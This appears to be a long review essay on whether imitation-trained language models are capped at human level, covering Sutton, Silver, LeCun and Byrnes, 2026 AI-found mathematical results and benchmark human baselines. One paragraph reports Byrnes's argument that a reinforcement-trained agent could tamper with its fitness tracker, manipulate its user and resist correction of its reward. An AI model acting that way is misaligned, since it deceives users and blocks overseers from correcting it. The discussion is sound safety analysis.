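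Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied a week or so later that imitation and RL are not really different in kind. Imitation is RL in which each episode lasts one token. This is nearly exact. Suppose that a model samples a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the true next token, $w$, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is $p(w)$, and RL would adjust its weights in the direction

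$$\nabla p(w) = p(w)\,\nabla \log p(w).$$

Next-token prediction uses $\nabla \log p(w)$. RL's average adjustment points the same way but is multiplied by $p(w)$. If the model gives the true token a probability of one in a thousand, RL's average adjustment is a thousand times smaller, because the model has to sample the token before it learns anything, whereas imitation shows it the token directly.

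The algebra is not an answer to Sutton's complaint, which is about where the reward comes from. Patel conceded that matching a person is not the same as being right about the world, but he thought the important question was whether imitation helps a model start learning from the truth. He thought the Olympiad results proved that it does, since nobody knows how to train a model to do such things from scratch. He borrowed Sutskever's comparison of human text with fossil fuel, but used it to defend imitation. Fossil fuel will run out, he argued, but nobody could have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without it.

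The history of Go programs supports both positions. The best programs learned without human games, but AlphaGo had already passed the human level after first training on human games.

Patel agreed with Sutton that these models don't learn on the job and that they learn very inefficiently. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, and the model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to get it. By comparison, 10,000 tokens of human text would supply about 25,000 bits at GPT-3's loss of about 2.5 bits per token. Sutton wants the agent to learn not from the reward alone but from everything it observes, by predicting what its actions will lead to. Patel thought developers might get a similar effect by letting a language model decide when to fine-tune itself. A reader commenting under *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* added that a whole system can learn continually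 even if the language model inside it stays fixed.

Patel expects language models to reach AGI first, and then to build successors along Sutton's lines. If they do, Sutton will have been right that his approach is best but wrong that language models are a dead end. Sutton gave no date or level at which language models would stop improving, so the most direct evidence against him would be a system that starts from human text, keeps learning about the physical world, and stays ahead of systems that learn from experience alone.

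Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with Javed, his former student. The lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about what a brain uses. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed consider synthetic data a big mistake, because the world is far more complicated than any simulator and an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

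### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered two months earlier. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). The investors include Sovereign AI, a British government fund (Sovereign AI, 2026).

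Sequoia Capital, another investor, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as RL with no pretraining and no human data. That is stricter than the essay, which allowed that a little human data might make a lot of independent learning possible. The plan also excludes the human data that the essay credited with making AI general.

Silver explained his reasons in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He too calls human data a fossil fuel, and he thinks the usual plan of reaching superintelligence through language models will fail. He gave the example of a language model released in a world where everyone believed the earth was flat. Unless the model could interact with the world, he said, it would retain this error, even if it kept improving its own code.

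That may be true of what such a model would write, which would make it a good example of the output version, but the model might still know better. Writers who believed the earth was flat would still have recorded ships sinking below the horizon and the round shadow on the moon during an eclipse, and a strong predictor might find that a round earth is the simplest explanation of both. The example also assumes a model that cannot act. A language model that could request measurements would be in much the same position as Silver's agent, with the advantage of having read the records. So the thought experiment supports giving AI access to the world, but it does little to show that AI should do without human text.

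Ineffable's hardest problem is probably how to begin training. An agent can start learning Go from random play, but one that acts at random in a chemistry laboratory or when attempting a proof will almost never earn a reward. Without pretraining to supply the first successes, the company needs another source, perhaps a long series of environments that start out very easy.

By September 2026 it had announced funding, staff and computing power, but no results. Six senior people had joined, including Junhyuk Oh, who runs its RL work and had earlier used AI to discover new RL algorithms. A broadly capable agent trained without human data would be strong evidence for Silver's approach. Evidence against his view of language models could come sooner, if a system built on one made the kind of scientific discovery he says it can't.

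### Zahavy and general relativity

Tom Zahavy, one of the DeepMind researchers behind AlphaProof, holds a narrower version of the objection, limited to scientific discovery. His paper "LLMs can't jump" (2026) divides scientific thinking into three kinds. Induction finds a general pattern in many cases, and he grants that language models are good at it. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, and AI is quickly mastering it too. Abduction, the "jump" in the title, proposes a new premise to explain observations, and Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism for it.

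Zahavy's example is general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone in free fall would not feel their own weight, and this suggested to him that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. He needed eight more years to turn the idea into a theory. Little in the data suggested it. Newton's theory worked almost everywhere, and its best-known failure was that Mercury's orbit turned by an extra 43 arcseconds a century. Pattern-fitting could account for that, as the astronomer Asaph Hall had shown in 1894 when he changed the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to about 2.00000016, which matched Mercury's orbit without explaining it. Zahavy wants AI to have a model of the physical world in which it could run thought experiments like Einstein's.

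Patel used a similar example when he summarised Sutton's position. He suggested that a model trained on everything written before 1900 probably wouldn't come up with relativity. This is a very demanding test of human-level ability. Practically no physicist came up with relativity either, so a model could fail the test and still outdo almost every living scientist.

One can also doubt that abduction needs its own mechanism. A model could propose thousands of premises, deduce what each implies and keep those that fit the observations, which would turn the jump into a search. Scoring the premises would be difficult, because Hall's exponent would have passed any test based on Mercury alone, and the bending of starlight, which made Einstein famous, was not observed until 1919. Without that evidence, a search in 1907 would have needed some other way to prefer the deeper idea, such as a reward for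 simplicity.

A new physical principle would count against Zahavy's view if a language model proposed it and experiments then confirmed it. He already concedes that language models can do deduction, so new proofs don't count against his view, however hard the theorem.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. He still holds the information version of the objection, so he proposes changing both the training data and what the model predicts.

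The design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, $E$, turns a video clip $x$ into a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor, $P$, then tries to work out the summary of what comes next, $y$, given an action $a$. Training lowers

$$\lVert P(E(x),a) - E(y)\rVert^2.$$

Since the error is measured between summaries, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the background. The error would also fall to zero if the encoder gave every clip the same summary, so the training has to prevent this. To act, the system uses the model to predict the outcomes of different action sequences and picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the summary of its goal.

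Meta had tested the idea before he left. V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of video, then from about 62 hours of robot arm recordings. It could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had not seen, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. A toddler does better, but the result shows that a system can learn something useful about physical objects with very little robot data.

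LeCun disagrees with Silver as much as with the makers of language models. He thinks trial and error is so wasteful that a system should use it only when its plans fail. His view would be less plausible if a model trained only on text could handle unfamiliar physical situations as well as a person.

### Byrnes on where the danger comes from

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees with much of this and finds it alarming. In "Foom & Doom", a pair of posts from June 2025, he argued that language models will probably not become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, closer to the brain's form of RL, eventually will. People built language, science and industry without any text from a smarter species to copy, and he doubts that language models could do anything comparable on their own.

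"You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn" (2026) gives a reason, using the example of a model that tries to imitate a person who spends years inventing a new field. To predict what this person will write at the end, the model has to know how those years of learning changed them. The only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run all of those steps, changing its weights along the way, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating. This version of the discovery objection accepts that an imitator can make discoveries that take a little new learning, but not ones that take a lot. Patel's reply to Sutton applies here too, because a model can learn a good deal within its context. Developers also retrain their models on the models' own results, which changes the weights, though in large and infrequent steps.

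Byrnes thinks the source of a model's ability matters for safety. In pretraining, a prediction about what a person would write directly becomes the model's behaviour. Brains don't work this way, since someone who expects a friend to swear doesn't swear as a result. A model trained this way picks up people's ordinary honesty and kindness along with their skills, much as Cohen and Hutter argued. RL selects actions for their results, so it favours honesty only where honesty is rewarded. If the abilities that go far beyond people's come from RL, they may not come with the good behaviour that models learn from imitation.

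Byrnes applied this to Silver and Sutton within weeks of their essay, in "The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem". The fitness assistant in their essay is rewarded based on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and a sufficiently capable one could increase its reward by tampering with the tracker or manipulating the user. Silver and Sutton's answer to such worries is that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, though they add that perfect success isn't guaranteed. For example, people could change the reward of a machine told to make paperclips before it used up the earth's resources. Byrnes objects that a capable agent has a reason to prevent the correction, because the change would count as a loss under its present reward.

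One of his two claims could be wrong even if the other is right. If a language model founded new sciences with only modest amounts of RL, that would count against his view of what imitation can do. His claim about danger would look weaker if developers trained a highly capable agent mainly by RL and it stayed honest when lying would have brought it more reward, including when it had good reason to think nobody would find out.

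## 2023–2026: Results set against the human record

Silver and Byrnes doubt that systems built on language models can make discoveries far beyond what people already know. In 2023 nobody could test this properly, because the tests that compared models with people used questions with known answers. By the end of 2026, models had answered several questions that no human expert had been able to answer.

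All of these systems had training beyond pretraining, and some worked for a very long time on a single problem. Their results are therefore direct evidence of what a system built on a language model can do, but only indirect evidence about pretraining, because they don't show whether the base model could have produced the same proofs. Someone who argues only that imitation caps models at human level can accept all the results and credit reinforcement learning. But if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a base model can already do, pretraining deserves the credit.

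### Exams and competitions

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, the standard of a good candidate for a profession. A later analysis ranked GPT-4 lower because the comparison group included many people who had failed before. In 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 achieved a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the standard of very strong school students. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants won.

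Tests like these can't show that a model has passed the human record, because people have already solved every problem on them and nobody can score more than full marks. Open problems don't have this limit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its technology had been key to a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and other results followed within weeks.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

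The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of $n$ numbers contains three that add up to zero. Trying every triple takes about $n^3$ steps. A better method sorts the list and then, for each number, moves two pointers inwards from the ends to look for a pair that cancels it, which takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and textbook methods take about $n^3$ steps for $n$ points. After decades of work, researchers had sped up both methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of $n$.

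Most of them had concluded that nobody would ever do better. In a draft from about 2024, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch called both conjectures widely believed. He printed the draft unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reason for believing the conjectures was that many people had tried and failed. He wished he had a better reason, like the one he had for believing that P ≠ NP, which was a theorem that a fast algorithm for one problem would give fast algorithms for a huge class of others.

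*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both conjectures with algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for APSP. The gains are far too small to be useful. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm saves about 1% of the running time on a list of a million numbers, and would halve it only on a list of about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. But the conjectures ruled out any reduction in the exponents 2 and 3, however small, and researchers had relied on them to argue that many other problems are hard.

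The new idea is a faster way to do part of a matrix multiplication. Suppose that $X$ has $N$ rows and $D$ columns, $Y$ has $D$ rows and $N$ columns, and $D$ is tiny compared with $N$. The product $XY$ has $N^2$ entries, of which someone wants at most $N^2/\sqrt{D}$. There were two obvious ways to get them, and the new algorithm beats both:

| Method | Operations, roughly | Per entry of $XY$, if $D=10$ and $N=10^{18}$ |
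|---|---|---|
| Compute each wanted entry separately | $N^2\sqrt{D}$ | 3.2 |
| Compute the whole product by a fast method from 1982 | $N^2$ | 1 |
| New algorithm | $N^2/D^{0.063}$ | 0.86 |

Don Coppersmith's 1982 method uses an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage found. The new algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but omits the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

People had already done the rest of the work. Finding the wanted entries amounts to counting triangles in a certain kind of network. Researchers had proved years earlier that a fast algorithm for this would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP, and had taken this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Much of the saving disappears in these conversions. For an intermediate problem called Exact Triangle, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9983, a saving of 0.0017. The conversion from 3SUM keeps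 half of that and the conversion from APSP keeps a third, so the exponents are $2-0.00085$ for 3SUM and $3-0.00057$ for APSP.

An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. It instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases, and wrote 16 million tokens without any human input. In September Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified the proof, replaced parts of it with published results, removed its dependence on random choices and extended it to a version in which the requests for entries arrive one at a time. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model formalized the main results in Lean, along with every earlier result they depend on.

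Vassilevska Williams had come close to the result herself. For years she had been telling students how one might refute some related conjectures from 2019. Her doctoral student Shyan Akmal had written up their failed attempts in notes that neither of them had touched since March 2023. Claude's proof used the same approach with a different mathematical identity. After seeing it, she gave the notes, Coppersmith's paper and the 2019 conjectures to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and told them to combine the three. Both refuted the conjectures in less than half an hour and found the triangle algorithm at the next prompt. Without the notes, each model failed in all three attempts.

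She concluded that people could have reached the result with about an hour of Claude's work. That supports the view that models recombine what people know, since every ingredient was decades old or already in a colleague's notes. But she knew the answer when she chose which documents to attach. Nobody chose documents for the internal model, which had to pick the right old identity out of the whole literature, the step where the experts had got stuck.

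Others quickly built on the result. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different algorithm for 3SUM and refuted the corresponding conjecture about finding $k$ numbers that add up to zero, for every odd $k$. Six weeks earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed the cases from $k = 4$ upwards as open.

### Fourier transforms and 3-SAT

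The Fourier transform converts $n$ measurements of a signal into the strengths of $n$ frequencies. Computing it directly takes about $n^2$ operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about $n \log n$, and no one has found a method whose operation count grows more slowly.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a Fourier transform algorithm that takes very slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, along with hundreds of other results. They include a way to multiply two $n$-digit numbers in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, which most experts had thought impossible. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform needs about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations, and no more, in linear circuits, the standard model in which each step adds multiples of two earlier values. For a million measurements, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 and its square root about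 4.5, so the number of operations falls by a factor of about 4.5, though constant factors could easily cancel the gain in practice.

People contributed much less to the October results than to the 3SUM paper. According to a *Quanta* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), an unreleased OpenAI model produced the results, and most of the 377 came from a single prompt. Someone still had to choose the questions, most of which had long been well known.

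Some of the results were checked more thoroughly than others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection compiled by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, marks the results that have a Lean proof and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others could have issues. The November theorem on the Fourier transform has a Lean proof. Another entry is a matrix multiplication algorithm with an exponent of at most 9/4. A day or two earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had given the best bound as just under 2.372.

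Three weeks later an Anthropic model refuted another standard conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c$ above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. The algorithm also counts the solutions. The paper has a Lean proof too, but according to a label on its page, the text is mostly AI-generated and people understand only some parts of it.

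### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and states that all its zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out an exact version. If the hypothesis is true, $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$, satisfies

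$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \qquad (x \ge 2657),$$

where $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula limits the estimate's error to 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026. He contributed much more to it than people had to the October results. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where functions take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, builds a function that is zero several times over at each point being counted. This method is hard to copy for whole numbers because it would require something like the derivative of a number. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem.

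After that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, involves theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, each playing the role of one of the repeated zeros in Stepanov's proof. Alpöge counts tens of such moments and admits he has little mastery of the mathematics in the later parts of the proof.

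His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with one of OpenAI's October results, which used a simpler form of Stepanov's method, so a model also produced part of the starting point.

There was no paper to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, 17 million lines of it. Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four things to check in a proof of this kind. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through them the next day:

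1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got identical output.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers isolated the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools matched it to the theorem Alpöge had proved.
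4. The proof must not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a proof of their own that they can't accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

Individual mathematicians also checked the proof. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof assumes no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated these checks on his university's computers, and a separately written checker accepted all 1.48 million definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend.

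Computers verified the proof well before any person could follow it. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said in the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, but proved none of them outright. Three days later someone posted a 76,000-line version of the Lean proof, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

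A fair objection to many of the October results is that AI companies may publish work on whichever famous problems suit their models. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it for decades as the problem whose solution by AI would be a warning sign.

The proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because an expert who had prepared for this problem since his student days chose the approach. The human record was therefore beaten by a person and a model working together. But he had not found a proof without the model, and neither had anyone else in 167 years.

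### Invariant subspaces

A matrix with complex entries always has an eigenvector, a direction that it stretches or rotates but doesn't mix with others. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace, because the matrix maps every point on the line to another point on it. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. More exactly, it asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. (A Hilbert space has lengths and angles, as ordinary space does.)

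In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without such a subspace on Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but need not have angles between them. The question stayed open for Hilbert spaces. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper arguing that the answer was yes.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper giving a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal Claude model. Company researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes the operator as stacked blocks that each shift things slightly and together leave no smaller closed subspace in place.

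The Lean proof has only 3,753 lines. Go Check Yourself, a group that audits such proofs, rebuilt it from the source files, and three separate checkers accepted it. The auditors also wrote out the theorem themselves to check that it concerned Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces, where the answer was already known. They then deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes the theorem false, because for any nonzero vector $x$, the finite combinations of $x, Tx, T^2x, \dots$ form a subspace that $T$ maps into itself and that is too small to fill the space. Lean rejected the altered version.

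This is the clearest of the 2026 cases in which a model beat the human record. The question was decades old, specialists had recently argued for the wrong answer, and people contributed little to the mathematics. People could follow the proof almost at once, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation within days. As in the other cases, though, a computer could check the proof, and people had posed the question.

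### Where people still do better

Paid work is harder to check than a proof. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model still falls short of the professional on most projects, but its success rate is more than sixteen times that of the best agent a year earlier. Human level on this index is below 100%, since a second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes do worse than the first.

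Models still fail at some tasks that almost anyone can do. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Small error rates add up this way even if a model has no particular blind spot. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try would get five independent tries all right 86% of the time.

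But visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. This fits LeCun's view that reading teaches little about what things look like. These models had also trained on images, though, so a lack of pictures can't be the only cause of the weakness.

Models are also weak at judging research. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Guessing would get 55 or more of the 92 right about one time in 25, so even the best score could be partly luck. Sarah Wang's rerun in November makes that more likely, because two newer models scored near chance, and one scored below it.

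TASTE can't show a model doing better than the experts, because it counts any disagreement with them as an error. Cunningham had warned about tests like this in 2023. But if the models had better judgment than the experts, one would still expect them to agree with the experts more often than chance. The latest models do no better than chance at predicting which of two research plans specialists will prefer, even though a model can produce a proof that settles a question specialists have failed to answer for decades. In mathematics, a model can use a checker to find out whether it has succeeded, and generations of mathematicians have already decided which questions matter.

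There is less evidence on physical tasks, and it is older. In 2025 Meta's V-JEPA 2 was still worse than a toddler at moving unfamiliar objects, though robots may have improved since. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but their developers built them for that one job, using far more driving data than a teenager gets in 20 hours of lessons.

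## How the meaning of human level moves in the debate

The imitation-ceiling objection says that a model trained to imitate human text cannot exceed human level, but "human" means something different in each phrase. "Human level" usually means what one person can do, while human text is the work of billions of people, many of whom wrote slowly, revised their work and used instruments. A table of star positions, for example, counts as human text even though nobody could have measured those positions by eye.

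If "human level" means the level of one person, it doesn't follow that imitation caps a model there, because a model that learns from everyone could outdo each of them. Suppose there are 1,000 fields, and the best specialist in each scores 100 in that field and 20 in all the others. Each specialist's average is (100 + 999 × 20) / 1,000 = 20.08. A model that scores 90 everywhere scores below the best specialist in every field, yet its average is more than four times as high as any specialist's. A model that matched the best specialist in every field would average 100, even though some person could match it in each field.

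If "human level" means the combined abilities of all people, the claim that imitation caps language models at human level is harder to refute but much less reassuring, because a model could stay below that ceiling and still know far more than any person who tried to supervise it.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, separate two ideas that people often confuse when they call human intelligence general. One is that an average educated person can do many kinds of thing, such as plan, move around and recognise objects. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. The researchers don't think either makes people general. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that even Magnus Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess,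 since it is easy to write a program that beats him.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people, with their limited time and memory, can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Whoever is right, machines can easily beat people at chess but can't easily match them at kitchen work, so a ceiling at human level would be much higher in some tasks than in others.

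### The 2020 dispute over "human-level"

In October 2020, someone asked on LessWrong what would happen if a future GPT-6 were a human-level AGI but cost $200 per page of output. This imagined model could predict internet text better than the best humans and, with the right prompt, write proofs and code about as good as the best in its training data.

One reader found the term "human-level AGI" confusing, and thought it was too narrow to be useful if it excluded systems that were superhuman in some respects. The reader suggested using the term for any system that can do every task people can do by writing text. The questioner answered that human-level was supposed to mean "not strongly superhuman at anything important", and not strongly subhuman at anything important either.

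The reader replied that the first system without a serious weakness would very likely have at least one great strength, and the questioner agreed. But then human-level AI, as the questioner defined it, might never exist. A system would be below human level until it lost its last serious weakness, and superhuman from then on. Someone using this definition could truthfully say every year that no AI had reached human level.

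Another participant thought that people in the discussion were imagining a system that could write pages as good as the best human experts' in any intellectual job. This participant would have called such a system superintelligent, and expected a human-level one to be superhuman at several things and worse than people at many others. The leading models of 2026 prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove and still misread pictures that almost anyone can read, so they fit this participant's description of human level well but not the questioner's.

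### Wilson, LeCun and the teenage driver

In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, said that AI beats most people on most written problems. LeCun replied with examples about robots and teenage drivers. Both can be right, because Wilson was talking about written problems and LeCun about physical skills and how quickly people learn them.

LeCun had been using the example of a teenager learning to drive for more than four years, so he did not introduce it only after models had succeeded on written tests. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) reports him saying that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the best driving systems needed millions or billions of labelled examples. In his March 2024 slides, LeCun added a ten-year-old who learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes.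 In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed the speed of learning new tasks as a general measure of intelligence.

Some details have changed. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun said in October 2026 that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, and that nobody has built robots that can do tasks without any training. Even the ten-year-old needed a few minutes to learn. (The Chinese article is based on a Korean newspaper's report, so the wording may not be exact.)

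The driving example also combines two standards. Learning in 20 hours is a standard for learning speed, while LeCun's other demand, a "Level 5" car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, is a standard for the finished skill. A car that reached Level 5 after billions of miles of practice would meet the second standard but not the first.

The 20 hours also leave out what the teenager learned from years of watching the world before the first lesson. A fair comparison would let a machine learn from video first, as V-JEPA 2 did before it learned from robot recordings. LeCun has a stronger case on housework, where robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI.

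LeCun no longer counts mathematics among the weaknesses of language models. His narrower claim may be true, but the results that led him to narrow it are still evidence against the earlier one.

### When the human score is too low

People can make the opposite mistake and call a model superhuman because it beat a weak human score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded that Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 89.8 for people. It cautioned that this did not mean AI had outscored people on every SuperGLUE test.

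Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined where the human scores came from. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, models answered 3,245 questions but people answered only 100. People scored 89.0%. With so few questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 3.1 \text{ percentage points},$$

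so their score on the full test could easily have been six points higher or lower. The highest score among the five leading models was 92.4%, too small a lead to show that it was better than people.

The human scores were also calculated in different ways. For one test, researchers averaged the scores of individual people. For most of the others, they took a majority vote, often among five people. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. In practice, people's errors overlap, so the gain is smaller. Even so, a model that scored 90% might beat a typical person and lose to a panel of five.

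Low pay may have reduced some of the human scores. People who took one test earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another, four people had an error rate of about 18%, but their pay was not reported.

Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage says shower gel is "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", yet the answer key says it is bad to wash your hair with it. For another question, the key marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader loses points on such questions, while a model may have learned the test's quirks from its training examples. When an earlier study of SuperGLUE's predecessor kept only the questions on which five people had all agreed, the comparison shifted by more than three points in people's favour.

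Models could also score well without the skill a test was meant to measure. Some could often tell whether a second sentence followed from a first without seeing the first. On a set of general-knowledge questions, one model's accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman. They added that the same flaws made it impossible to claim that people were still better.

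Today's models are far more capable, but it still matters how high the human score is. On OSWorld, which tests whether an AI agent can carry out tasks on a computer, the best accuracy rose during 2025 from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of the human score. That puts the human score at about 72%, so an agent could beat it and still fail more than a quarter of the tasks.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report how many people took a test, what their qualifications were and how the developers recruited them. It also recommends describing any differences between the human test and the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The developers provided many of the recommended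 details inconsistently and left a few out of all three reports. The missing details make the human scores harder to judge, but don't show that the scores were too low.

Without a human score for comparison, AI can also look worse than it is. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop on its own and lost $62,000 in the first four months. New shops run by people often lose money too, so the loss alone is weak evidence of poor judgment. Better evidence is that the AI also fell behind on the rent and granted staff leave without thinking.

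### One system on several standards

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

The table compares some of Astra's results with the usual meanings of human level and with LeCun's standard. "Untested" means that none of these results bears on the standard.

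| Standard | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A typical person | Needed fewer actions than the median person in unfamiliar games | Above, in these games |
| The best specialist in one task | No comparison with the best specialist | Untested |
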